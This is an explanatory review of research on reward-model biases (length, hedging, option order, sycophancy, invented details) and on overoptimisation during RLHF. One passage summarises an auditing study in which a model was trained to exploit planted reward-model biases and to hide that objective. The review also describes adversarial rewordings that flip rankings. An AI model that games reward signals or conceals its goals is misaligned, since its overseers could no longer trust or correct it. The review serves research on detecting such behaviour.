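|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
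| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

The length test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote each correct solution at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often at either length.

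DeBERTa did no better than chance at scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones at normal length, but it scored the correct solution higher 84 per cent of the time when that solution was padded. Padding lowered the accuracy of all four newer models by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected, so that a short wrong solution can score higher than a long correct one.

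That explanation is plausible, but they didn't retrain a model without the curation to test it. The penalty may also be partly deserved. The paper describes checking the original solutions but not the padded ones, and a small language model could have introduced a mistake in the 300 extra words.

A second measurement suggests that the penalty appears mainly when someone deliberately pads a solution. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each of several hundred GSM8K problems. Among solutions to the same problem, the correlation between length and reward was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa.

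### Hedged answers

The remaining matched tests used multiple-choice questions from four collections covering school mathematics, academic subjects, factual questions and mixed reasoning tasks. To test hedging, the researchers put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. They consider it reasonable for a reward model to prefer the direct version of a correct answer, but a hedged correct answer should still score higher than any wrong one. If both answers are wrong, the hedged one should score higher.

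Hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the school mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong answer only 26.5 per cent of the time. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher, which is also undesirable. AllenAI's model was an exception on the factual questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63 per cent of the time.

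The preference for directness hardly depended on whether a reward model judged the question correctly. On the academic questions, Skywork's Llama model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 99.7 per cent of the cases it otherwise judged correctly and 98.6 per cent of those it got wrong.

In a related test, Fein and colleagues labelled each correct answer "low", "medium" and "high" confidence in turn and noted which label earned the highest reward. They then correlated that label with whether the reward model had picked the correct answer without labels. The correlation ranged from zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, so giving the highest reward to the high-confidence label was at best a weak sign that a model could judge the question.

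Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more errors in confident answers. Similar mistakes in preference labels could have taught reward models to prefer such answers. But the preference could also come from the test's format. A multiple-choice answer is only a few words long, so the hedge makes up most of the text, and the test used a single wording.

### The order of the options

In one version of the position test, the question ends with four options separated by commas, and the correct option is listed either first or last. This test is the cleanest of the set because the correct answer has the same wording in both cases, so its quality can't differ.

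Every reward model's accuracy nevertheless depended on the order of the options for at least some questions. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, scoring 37 points higher on school mathematics. The newer models generally did better when it came first. For Skywork's Llama model, the gap was 24 points on school mathematics but zero on the mixed reasoning tasks.

In another version, the options are labelled A to D. Fein and colleagues placed the correct option in each position in turn and calculated the standard deviation of the four accuracy rates. They report a range of 2 to 28 per cent, although the lowest value in their detailed results is 0.8 points, for Skywork's Llama model on academic questions. These tests change the prompt and not the answer, so a policy couldn't raise its reward by adding something to its text, but it could still learn to favour the first option in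 a user's list.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is" and one of the answer options to the user's message. They counted only questions on which the reward model ranked the correct answer first without this addition. This excludes cases in which favoring the user's answer might be sensible because the model can't identify the correct answer on its own.

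When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. When the suggestion was correct, they should have favoured it every time, since they had ranked the same answer first without the suggestion. AllenAI's model did so in 99.6 per cent of cases, Skywork's Llama model in 89 per cent and DeBERTa in 60 per cent.

DeBERTa thus preferred the user's suggestion about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. It also stopped preferring many correct answers once the user endorsed them, which deference can't explain. Any extra sentence in the prompt apparently disturbs its scores, which probably accounts for some of its apparent sycophancy too. A control in which the user adds a remark without suggesting an answer would show how much, but the paper doesn't report one. Deference is a more likely explanation for AllenAI's results, because the model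 preferred nearly all the correct suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones.

### Familiar writing styles

Fein and colleagues report one last test alongside the matched ones, a correlation to check whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers to real user prompts and calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to each answer, adjusted for length. They then subtracted the median of the other nine from each language model's score. A high result means the answer looks more typical of that language model than of the rest.

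The correlations between this value and the reward were weak, with an average size between 0.08 and 0.12 depending on the reward model, but they reached almost 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues conclude that reward models score recognisable styles higher or lower, perhaps because their training data contained answers from those language models.

The detailed results give reason for doubt. All five reward models had their highest positive correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of them, DeBERTa, came out in 2023, before that language model existed, so it can't have learned the style from the model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply assign higher probability to good answers than the other nine language models. The two Skywork models built on Qwen3 also showed little preference for their own base models, with correlations of 0.06 and −0.05.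 To separate style from quality, researchers would need the same answer written in two styles.

### Errors that one direction captures

Fein and colleagues divided the errors into two groups according to how simply the reward model represents them. They averaged the model's last internal state over answers with a feature, such as hedging, and over answers without it. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space. They then removed the part of each text's representation along that direction and measured the error again.

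Length, hedging and position errors shrank, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The researchers call these errors low-complexity, and call sycophancy and sensitivity to style high-complexity, meaning that no single direction captures the error without also capturing something useful. In Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, for example, removing the direction for agreement reduced how often the model sided with a wrong user on the mixed reasoning tasks from 36.5 to 16 per cent. But correct suggestions from the user also helped less, fixing 17 per cent of the answers the model would otherwise have got wrong, down from 57 per cent.

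The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The researchers had to remove several directions for position, and on the lettered questions this made a significant difference in only three of the five models. For style, the paper does not report removing a direction from the reward model and measuring the error again. It does report how well a simple classifier could detect each feature from the model's internal numbers before and after the researchers removed one direction. On the AUC scale, where guessing scores 0.5, detection fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style and from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54 for position. By this measure, style looks more like position than like a feature spread over many directions.

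For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. It did poorly, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77. Agreement itself may therefore be as simple to represent as length, while the reward model lacks a clear internal distinction between justified and unjustified agreement. A developer can safely remove the signal from an option's position in a list because position never affects whether the option is right, but agreement is sometimes relevant to correctness. The division may partly reflect how useful a feature is, not only how complex its representation is.

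The division also does not show where an error came from. DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and the newer models' penalty for them both belong to the low-complexity group, although they are opposite errors and probably have different origins in the training data. Fein and colleagues call the division descriptive. To trace a cause, researchers would have to change the training data and retrain, as Movva and colleagues did with votes against refusals.

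### Edits that should change nothing

Another kind of test applies the same edit to both answers in a pair and checks whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of edit to pairs from RewardBench and tested ten of the top-scoring reward models on that benchmark. Some edits were mechanical, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt and both answers. Others imitated ordinary noise, including typing errors, paraphrases, and errors from converting text to speech and back. Because both answers change in the same way, a loss of style should affect them about equally.

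Accuracy fell substantially for all ten models, and for some edits it dropped below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always presents its final answer in a box, while the wrong solution always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95 per cent to 73. A reward model that relied only on the mathematics would have kept its score. Some edits left the ranking of the answers intact but changed the rewards drastically, which could still affect reinforcement learning.

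Some edits might also mislead a person. In one, Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct computer code and "good" to every line of the incorrect code. The comments don't change how the programs run, but a reader might take them as information. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) has the same problem. One of its examples asks when the signing of the US Declaration of Independence officially took place. The reward model favours the correct date, 2 August 1776, until a warning that the response may be misleading is added after it and a statement that the response is safe is added after the wrong date. The paper treats this edit as preserving meaning, but a person who didn't know the date could reasonably be swayed by the warning.

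The same paper also uses the reward model's gradients to find the words that most affect its score, then has GPT-4o reword them repeatedly until the ranking flips. This search can show that a harmful rewording exists, but not how often one would occur by chance. Wu and colleagues' fixed edits measure that better.

### The same pairs judged by people

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers need another way to decide whether a feature's effect is an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human choices as the standard for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of answers by rewriting twice, as in RATE. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the answer that each of four reward models scored higher. All four models were trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

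The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60 per cent of pairs, whereas people preferred it in 34 per cent. They scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for people, so they penalised jargon far less than people did, though they didn't favour it. They chose the vaguer answer in about 61 per cent of pairs, also well above the human rate. Both the reward models and people preferred lists in nearly 90 per cent. The reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time.

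Reward models and people can choose the agreeable answer equally often but in different pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 41 per cent of pairs, but the human judgements were themselves close to random. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among three judges by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. Random choices would average 75 per cent by this measure, and the judges averaged 74 per cent on sycophancy and 72 on length. No reward model could have predicted such verdicts pair by pair, so the overall preference rates are more reliable evidence than the disagreement rates. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 86 per cent, but there the judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

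To find the source of these preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, that answer was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and preference averaged 0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people across all five features. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the labels into strong preferences. The rates for lists and jargon don't clearly support this. Reward models chose answers with jargon less often than those answers were chosen in the training data, and people chose lists in the rewritten pairs about as often as the reward models did.

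### From checkable questions to open-ended ones

Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with verifiable answers. Results can differ on open-ended tasks. The newer Skywork models penalised length on padded mathematics solutions, but on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly open-ended prompts, they gave slightly higher rewards to longer answers, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13 among 64 answers to the same prompt. This doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may be better on those prompts. But a developer who added a bonus for length because of the mathematics result could end up over-rewarding long answers to open-ended prompts.

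The sycophancy results don't transfer directly either. In Fein and colleagues' test, siding with the user meant endorsing a false answer, while in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs it meant validating an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A reward model could do badly on one test and well on the other.

These studies did not test the effects of position and hedging on open-ended questions. The finding that a reward model can respond to the order of options probably holds more widely, because it doesn't depend on having an answer key. The size of the hedging penalty is a less reliable guide to open-ended questions, because a single cautious phrase makes up much less of a long answer, and caution is often appropriate when a question has no settled answer.

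These tests also don't measure whether reward models treat dialects or social groups differently. Fein and colleagues name fairness as another abstract concept that a simple correction may not fix, but neither they nor Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it. Dialect would suit the matched-pair design, since a rewrite could keep an answer's content and change only the variety of English. The rewriting model would have to write the dialect convincingly, though, because a lower score might otherwise reflect only a poor imitation.

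## Searches for errors nobody named in advance

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to hedging and to the order of options, and found that they do. But matched pairs can't reveal a preference that nobody has thought to test for. Movva and colleagues avoided this limit for preference datasets by learning features from the answers instead of listing them in advance. Other researchers have tried to search trained reward models without a predefined list of features.

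### Scoring every one-token reply

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. A model's vocabulary is finite, so a researcher can score every one-token reply. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten reward models that ranked high on RewardBench. They scored every token as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2.

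Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest and violent words and slurs lowest. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and many fragments of computer code near the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "blacks" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data, and that the reward models therefore learned to give low scores to the words themselves.

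A search for longer replies gives this explanation some support. There are at least 16 billion possible two-token replies, too many to score individually, so the researchers used an algorithm that starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the reward model's gradients. "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring strings for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. A reward model that had learned hostility to the group should have given the word a high score as an answer for the worst thing. The low scores in both cases suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group.

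The scores were also skewed in all ten reward models, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring far above the rest. This may only mean that few tokens are sensible answers to the question. The researchers got more telling results by comparing the scores with dictionaries that rate the emotional tone of words. In eight of the ten models, the same difference in tone changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, as they should. On average, the scores for that question separated negative words more sharply than positive ones, but only five of the ten models showed this pattern.

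Christian and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people weigh good points more when choosing an option and bad points more when rejecting one. They suggest that asking labellers only which answer is better, not which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers apart. The two questions yield the same information in the Bradley-Terry model, so any such effect would have to come from how people respond to the wording, and testing for it would require new labels.

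Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, this effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", but in only five for "greatest" and two for "best".

To compare these scores with human judgement, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The researchers measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model therefore agreed with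 the users on about 65 per cent of pairs and with another reward model on about 78 per cent.

The users of one website are not a representative sample. They also saw pictures and answered a vaguer question, so 0.29 is a poor measure of how often the reward models are wrong. Some individual gaps are harder to dismiss. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The figures for "Human sexual activity" were 45th and 5,913th.

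Agreement was higher among the users' top 100 items (tau = 0.19) than among their bottom 100 (tau = 0.08), which Christian and colleagues take as further evidence that reward models are less discerning about bad things. This evidence is weak, because with only 100 items chance alone typically moves tau by about 0.07.

### Values inherited from the base model

To test whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" extended to more words and prompts, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success"), and communion, relationships with others ("friends"). Across 27 prompts about the best thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. Across 27 prompts about the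 worst thing, the pattern reversed.

The language models underneath differ in the same way. To show this, the researchers treated Llama as if someone had fine-tuned it from Gemma and calculated the implicit reward, as in DPO, from the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token. Raw ratios can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they gave each token the score

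½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.21. One that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost nothing, although its ratio is 500 times larger. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score in the whole shared vocabulary. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

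The team then trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference pairs and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped closing. On another dataset, about 100,000 pairs seemed enough to remove most of the gap. But with that many pairs, a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, and those built on Llama or Gemma. A gap also remained in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their developer had used a method that deliberately preserves abilities of the base model.

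Only the base model differed in these runs, so it must have caused the gap. It is less clear whether the gap is an error, because there is no reference ranking of love and freedom. The labels may contain few comparisons that bear on the choice, so each reward model may rely on what it learned before training on human preferences. In that case neither model contradicts its labels, but at least one must misrepresent what the labellers would have said if asked.

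### Letting a language model propose the features

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in full answers, which have the length, layout and line of argument that one-token replies lack. They had language models propose features and then test them. They applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork that led RewardBench 2 at the time.

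The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as requests for help with Python code, and used a language model to generate user prompts for each. Several open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model was given the answers with their scores and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, because it might then have repeated those described in its training data.

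Models then rewrote each answer in two versions, one with the proposed feature and one without. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward on average and the judge, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the version with the feature less than half the time. The search kept the candidates that did best on these two conditions together, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the cycle.

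| Step | Feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The search found that the reward model prefers redundant spaces, which few people would have thought to test. It reached this finding by varying earlier features, the first of which came from a single typing error in one sampled answer. The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect would have stopped there. They presumably survived because the judge disliked them so much. The preference for redundant spaces appeared in most, but not all, topics that call for conversational prose.

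Another candidate from the automatic search, found using prompts about events that never happened, was a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of a broader preference for specific, plausible and false details, and wrote a description of that preference themselves. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the invented version only 16 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93 per cent chance that a labeller picks the fabrication.

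To guard against false alarms, the researchers re-tested the surviving candidates on new prompts with rewriting models from three companies, corrected for the number of tests, and removed duplicates and harmless features by hand. This left 17 candidates from seven topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten had a statistically significant effect on both the reward and the judge. The other seven may still be real, because the last test was strict.

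However, a feature can produce a significant result without being undesirable. The 17 candidates include suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, and adding steps for reporting unethical behaviour to the police. Whether either is an error depends heavily on the judge. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar loop to language models that act as judges, which can have biases of their own.

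### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang and colleagues' search starts over for every topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to describe, for any two answers, what made the reward model score one higher. This language model first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then produces several candidate explanations for each pair. A rewriting model tests each candidate by editing the answers. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. A round of DPO then trains the explaining model to prefer explanations that pass both tests over those that don't.

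After this training, 38 to 48 per cent of explanations for new pairs passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, and independently in the two tests, a quarter would pass both.

Each test compares a rewritten answer with the original. Reber and colleagues showed that this comparison can mislead when the rewriting model also tidies the text. Requiring an explanation to pass the tests in both directions gives some protection, because tidying that raises every score would help it pass the first test but make it fail the second.

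To look for recurring biases, He and colleagues collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral. GPT-5.5 then grouped the explanations that remained after the rewriting tests and filtered out preferences that reflect real quality, such as answering the question directly. This left six mechanisms: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, straying into neighbouring topics, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. In an example of the last, the writer forecasts that a model will reach about 70 per cent accuracy and claims 80 to 90 per cent confidence in that forecast. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise vague hedging, which is compatible with this result if putting a number on doubt makes the writer sound expert.

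Fifty pairs is a small sample, and a language model decided which preferences were superficial. He and colleagues then used the mechanisms to repair the reward model, which is also the aim of *BiasReducer* (2026). They inserted the mechanisms into rejected answers and trained the model further on the resulting pairs. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial cues, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the right mechanisms. Targeting made more difference on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose by 5.5 points with the targeted data and 1.1 points with ordinary data.

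### Looking for features inside the reward model

Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on preference data, but these can also split a reward model's internal activations into features that are rarely active. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, so that they could list the features that raise the reward and pick out the suspicious ones.

Sparse autoencoders have so far been disappointing for open-ended searches. A reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) asked whether the method was better than reading the text a model scores highly. The reply was pessimistic about using the method to find spurious features across a large dataset, since it had not found all the features that affected the reward. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, but had less success with them than with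 the pipeline they eventually chose.

Detecting a known kind of failure has gone better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses sparse autoencoders to recognise pairs of answers that someone has edited to reverse the reward model's ranking. For each pair, the method computes how much every feature differs between the two answers, and a small neural network classifies the pair as original or edited. On HH-RLHF pairs reversed by paraphrasing, the classifier was right 92 to 95 per cent of the time across four reward models. With raw activations instead of features, it was right only 51 to 56 per cent of the time, close to guessing.

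Part of this advantage may come from the order of the calculation. Both versions average over all the tokens in an answer, which can blur a signal carried by a few words, but the autoencoder picks out its features before averaging. Also, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the classifier could be detecting GPT-4o's style rather than instability. Paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged would make a good control.

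The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of edit and each dataset, so they had to know what they were looking for and have examples of it. A classifier would also raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose one pair in 100 is unstable and the classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of both unstable and sound pairs. Among 10,000 pairs, it would flag 95 unstable ones and 495 sound ones.

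### Planted biases and a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real reward model, so nobody can count how many a search has missed. One way to get such a list is to plant the errors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic built around 52 invented reward-model biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor.

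Marks and colleagues planted 52 biases in a language model's training rather than discovering them in a real reward model. They trained the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the biases as established fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, partly by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47. The language model also began to exploit the other five, which had appeared only in the documents, and in further tests it exploited new ones described in the prompt. The researchers conclude that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They also trained it to conceal this tendency.

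Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The three with access to the model and its training data uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. All three successful teams found the small part of the training data that discussed the biases. The fastest used a sparse autoencoder on the language model, but the researchers later found that an ordinary search by text similarity could have led to the same documents.

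The researchers acknowledge that the exercise may have been too easy for teams with the data, because real reward models come with no documents that describe their errors. Its more lasting use is for testing other methods against a known list of biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model for this purpose in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's next-token scores with those of its base model on ordinary web text, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often promoted. One pass produced tokens related to about a third of the 52 planted biases. This is a rare measurement of how much a search misses, though the method examines policies rather than reward models.

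### What the searches miss and what they cost

On reward models themselves, Wang and colleagues come closest to such a measurement. They added an artificial bonus to a reward model's scores for one of three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists. The step that proposes hypotheses often named the right feature, even when the researchers hid the bonus in random noise. It did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature. Each condition had only ten trials, so the success rates are rough. The three features are also common and well known, so the results are weak evidence about whether the step would find strange or rare ones. The test covered only the first step of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search has probably not overlooked anything obvious and pervasive, but that 13 of the 20 topics yielded no candidates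 and more biases probably remain.

Exhaustive token search scores every one-token reply to the chosen prompts, but it doesn't cover longer replies or other prompts. It takes little compute, needs no rewriting model or judge, and gives exact scores. False alarms can arise only when someone interprets the list, for example by reading a low score for an odd one-word answer as contempt for what the word names. Wang and colleagues' pipeline covers ordinary answers and needs only the reward model's scores, so an outsider could run it on a closed system that reveals them. The judge is its main expense, which is why they studied only Skywork models. RewardExplainer does much of its computation during training and can then explain a new pair in one step, but it fails often enough that each explanation still needs testing. Sparse autoencoders require the reward model's weights and a separate training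 run for each layer studied.

A better test of coverage would combine the two kinds of planting. Researchers would train a reward model on labels altered to favour several unusual features, some of them rare, and give it to investigators who did not know the list. The altered labels would spread each bias across thousands of ordinary preference pairs, so no single document could reveal it.

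## Optimisation experiments: how errors reach the fine-tuned model

In their search, Wang and colleagues found a reward model that overrates redundant spaces and invented details. Whether a policy trained on that reward model would start producing them depends on the size of the error, how often the policy already produces them, and how hard the developer optimises.

### How optimisation multiplies an error

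Suppose that 10 per cent of the reference policy's answers have a feature, the reward model overrates that feature by 1 point, and all answers otherwise earn the same reward. The formula for the optimal policy implies that fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(1/β). The odds start at 1 to 9. With β = 0.5, they grow by a factor of 7.4, and 45 per cent of the fine-tuned policy's answers have the feature. With β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the share is 94 per cent.

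Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. If 10 per cent of samples have the feature and the reward model always scores them above those without it, best-of-16 returns an answer with the feature unless all 16 samples lack it. The chance of that is 0.9 to the power of 16, or 19 per cent, so 81 per cent of the selected answers have the feature.

The result depends heavily on how common the feature was to begin with:

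| Share of answers before | Optimal policy, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | Best-of-16, feature always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.15% | 0.016% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for any feature. When optimisation is weak, the change in a feature's frequency is approximately its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For a feature that is either present or absent, it equals

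p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it),

where p is the share of the policy's answers that have the feature. In the example this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. The same rule holds at every later stage if the covariance is taken over the answers of the current policy, as one can check by differentiating the formula for the optimal policy with respect to 1/β. Once half the answers have the feature, the covariance is 0.25, so the feature spreads almost three times as fast as it did at the start.

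The rule explains why a small average error can matter so much. If a reward model overrates a tenth of all answers by 1 point, its average error is only 0.1 points per answer, but optimisation can make those answers more common. The rule also explains why a large error can be harmless. If the policy never writes the overrated answers, p is zero and optimisation has nothing to increase.

The covariance includes everything that accompanies a feature, whether or not the reward model responds to the feature itself. If informative answers tend to be long, training against a reward model that rewards information but not length will still make answers longer. So neither a regression coefficient nor a matched-pair effect predicts what training will do. For example, the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise padded mathematics solutions, but length and reward were almost uncorrelated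 among the solutions a language model sampled, so optimisation would at first barely change length.

### A large reward model in place of people

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need a measure of quality that stays independent of the reward model as the policy changes. Collecting fresh human judgements at every stage is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each. The gold model then scored the resulting policies' answers.

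The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N, and
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes the early gains and b how quickly errors reduce them. Further optimisation starts to do harm where the slope reaches zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. A developer who stops before that point ends up with a better policy than the initial one, despite the errors. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so its fit beyond N = 1,000 was a prediction.

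Larger proxies had a smaller b and so tolerated more optimisation. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner, though they tried only these two sizes.

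Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, selecting answers with high proxy scores would select partly for quality and partly for noise. Only half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

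Later experiments extended these results to other methods and more recent models. DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods still overoptimise, and that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes them when GPT-4's verdicts are the measure of quality. In the same experiments, small models and models kept close to the reference policy relied more on simple features such as length.

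Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that after M comparisons no policy within a divergence of K can improve average quality by more than

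σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p here stands for the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can at best identify the best of those, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the limit.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score closely followed √(ln M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in ln M fitted about as well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows a square root. Over this range, 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) by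 only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers to imitate the optimal policy, but did not train a policy. They located each peak with the gold model, which a real developer does not have. Both this study and Gao's treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so they measure how a proxy fails to copy its labeller but cannot show what happens when the labeller makes systematic mistakes.

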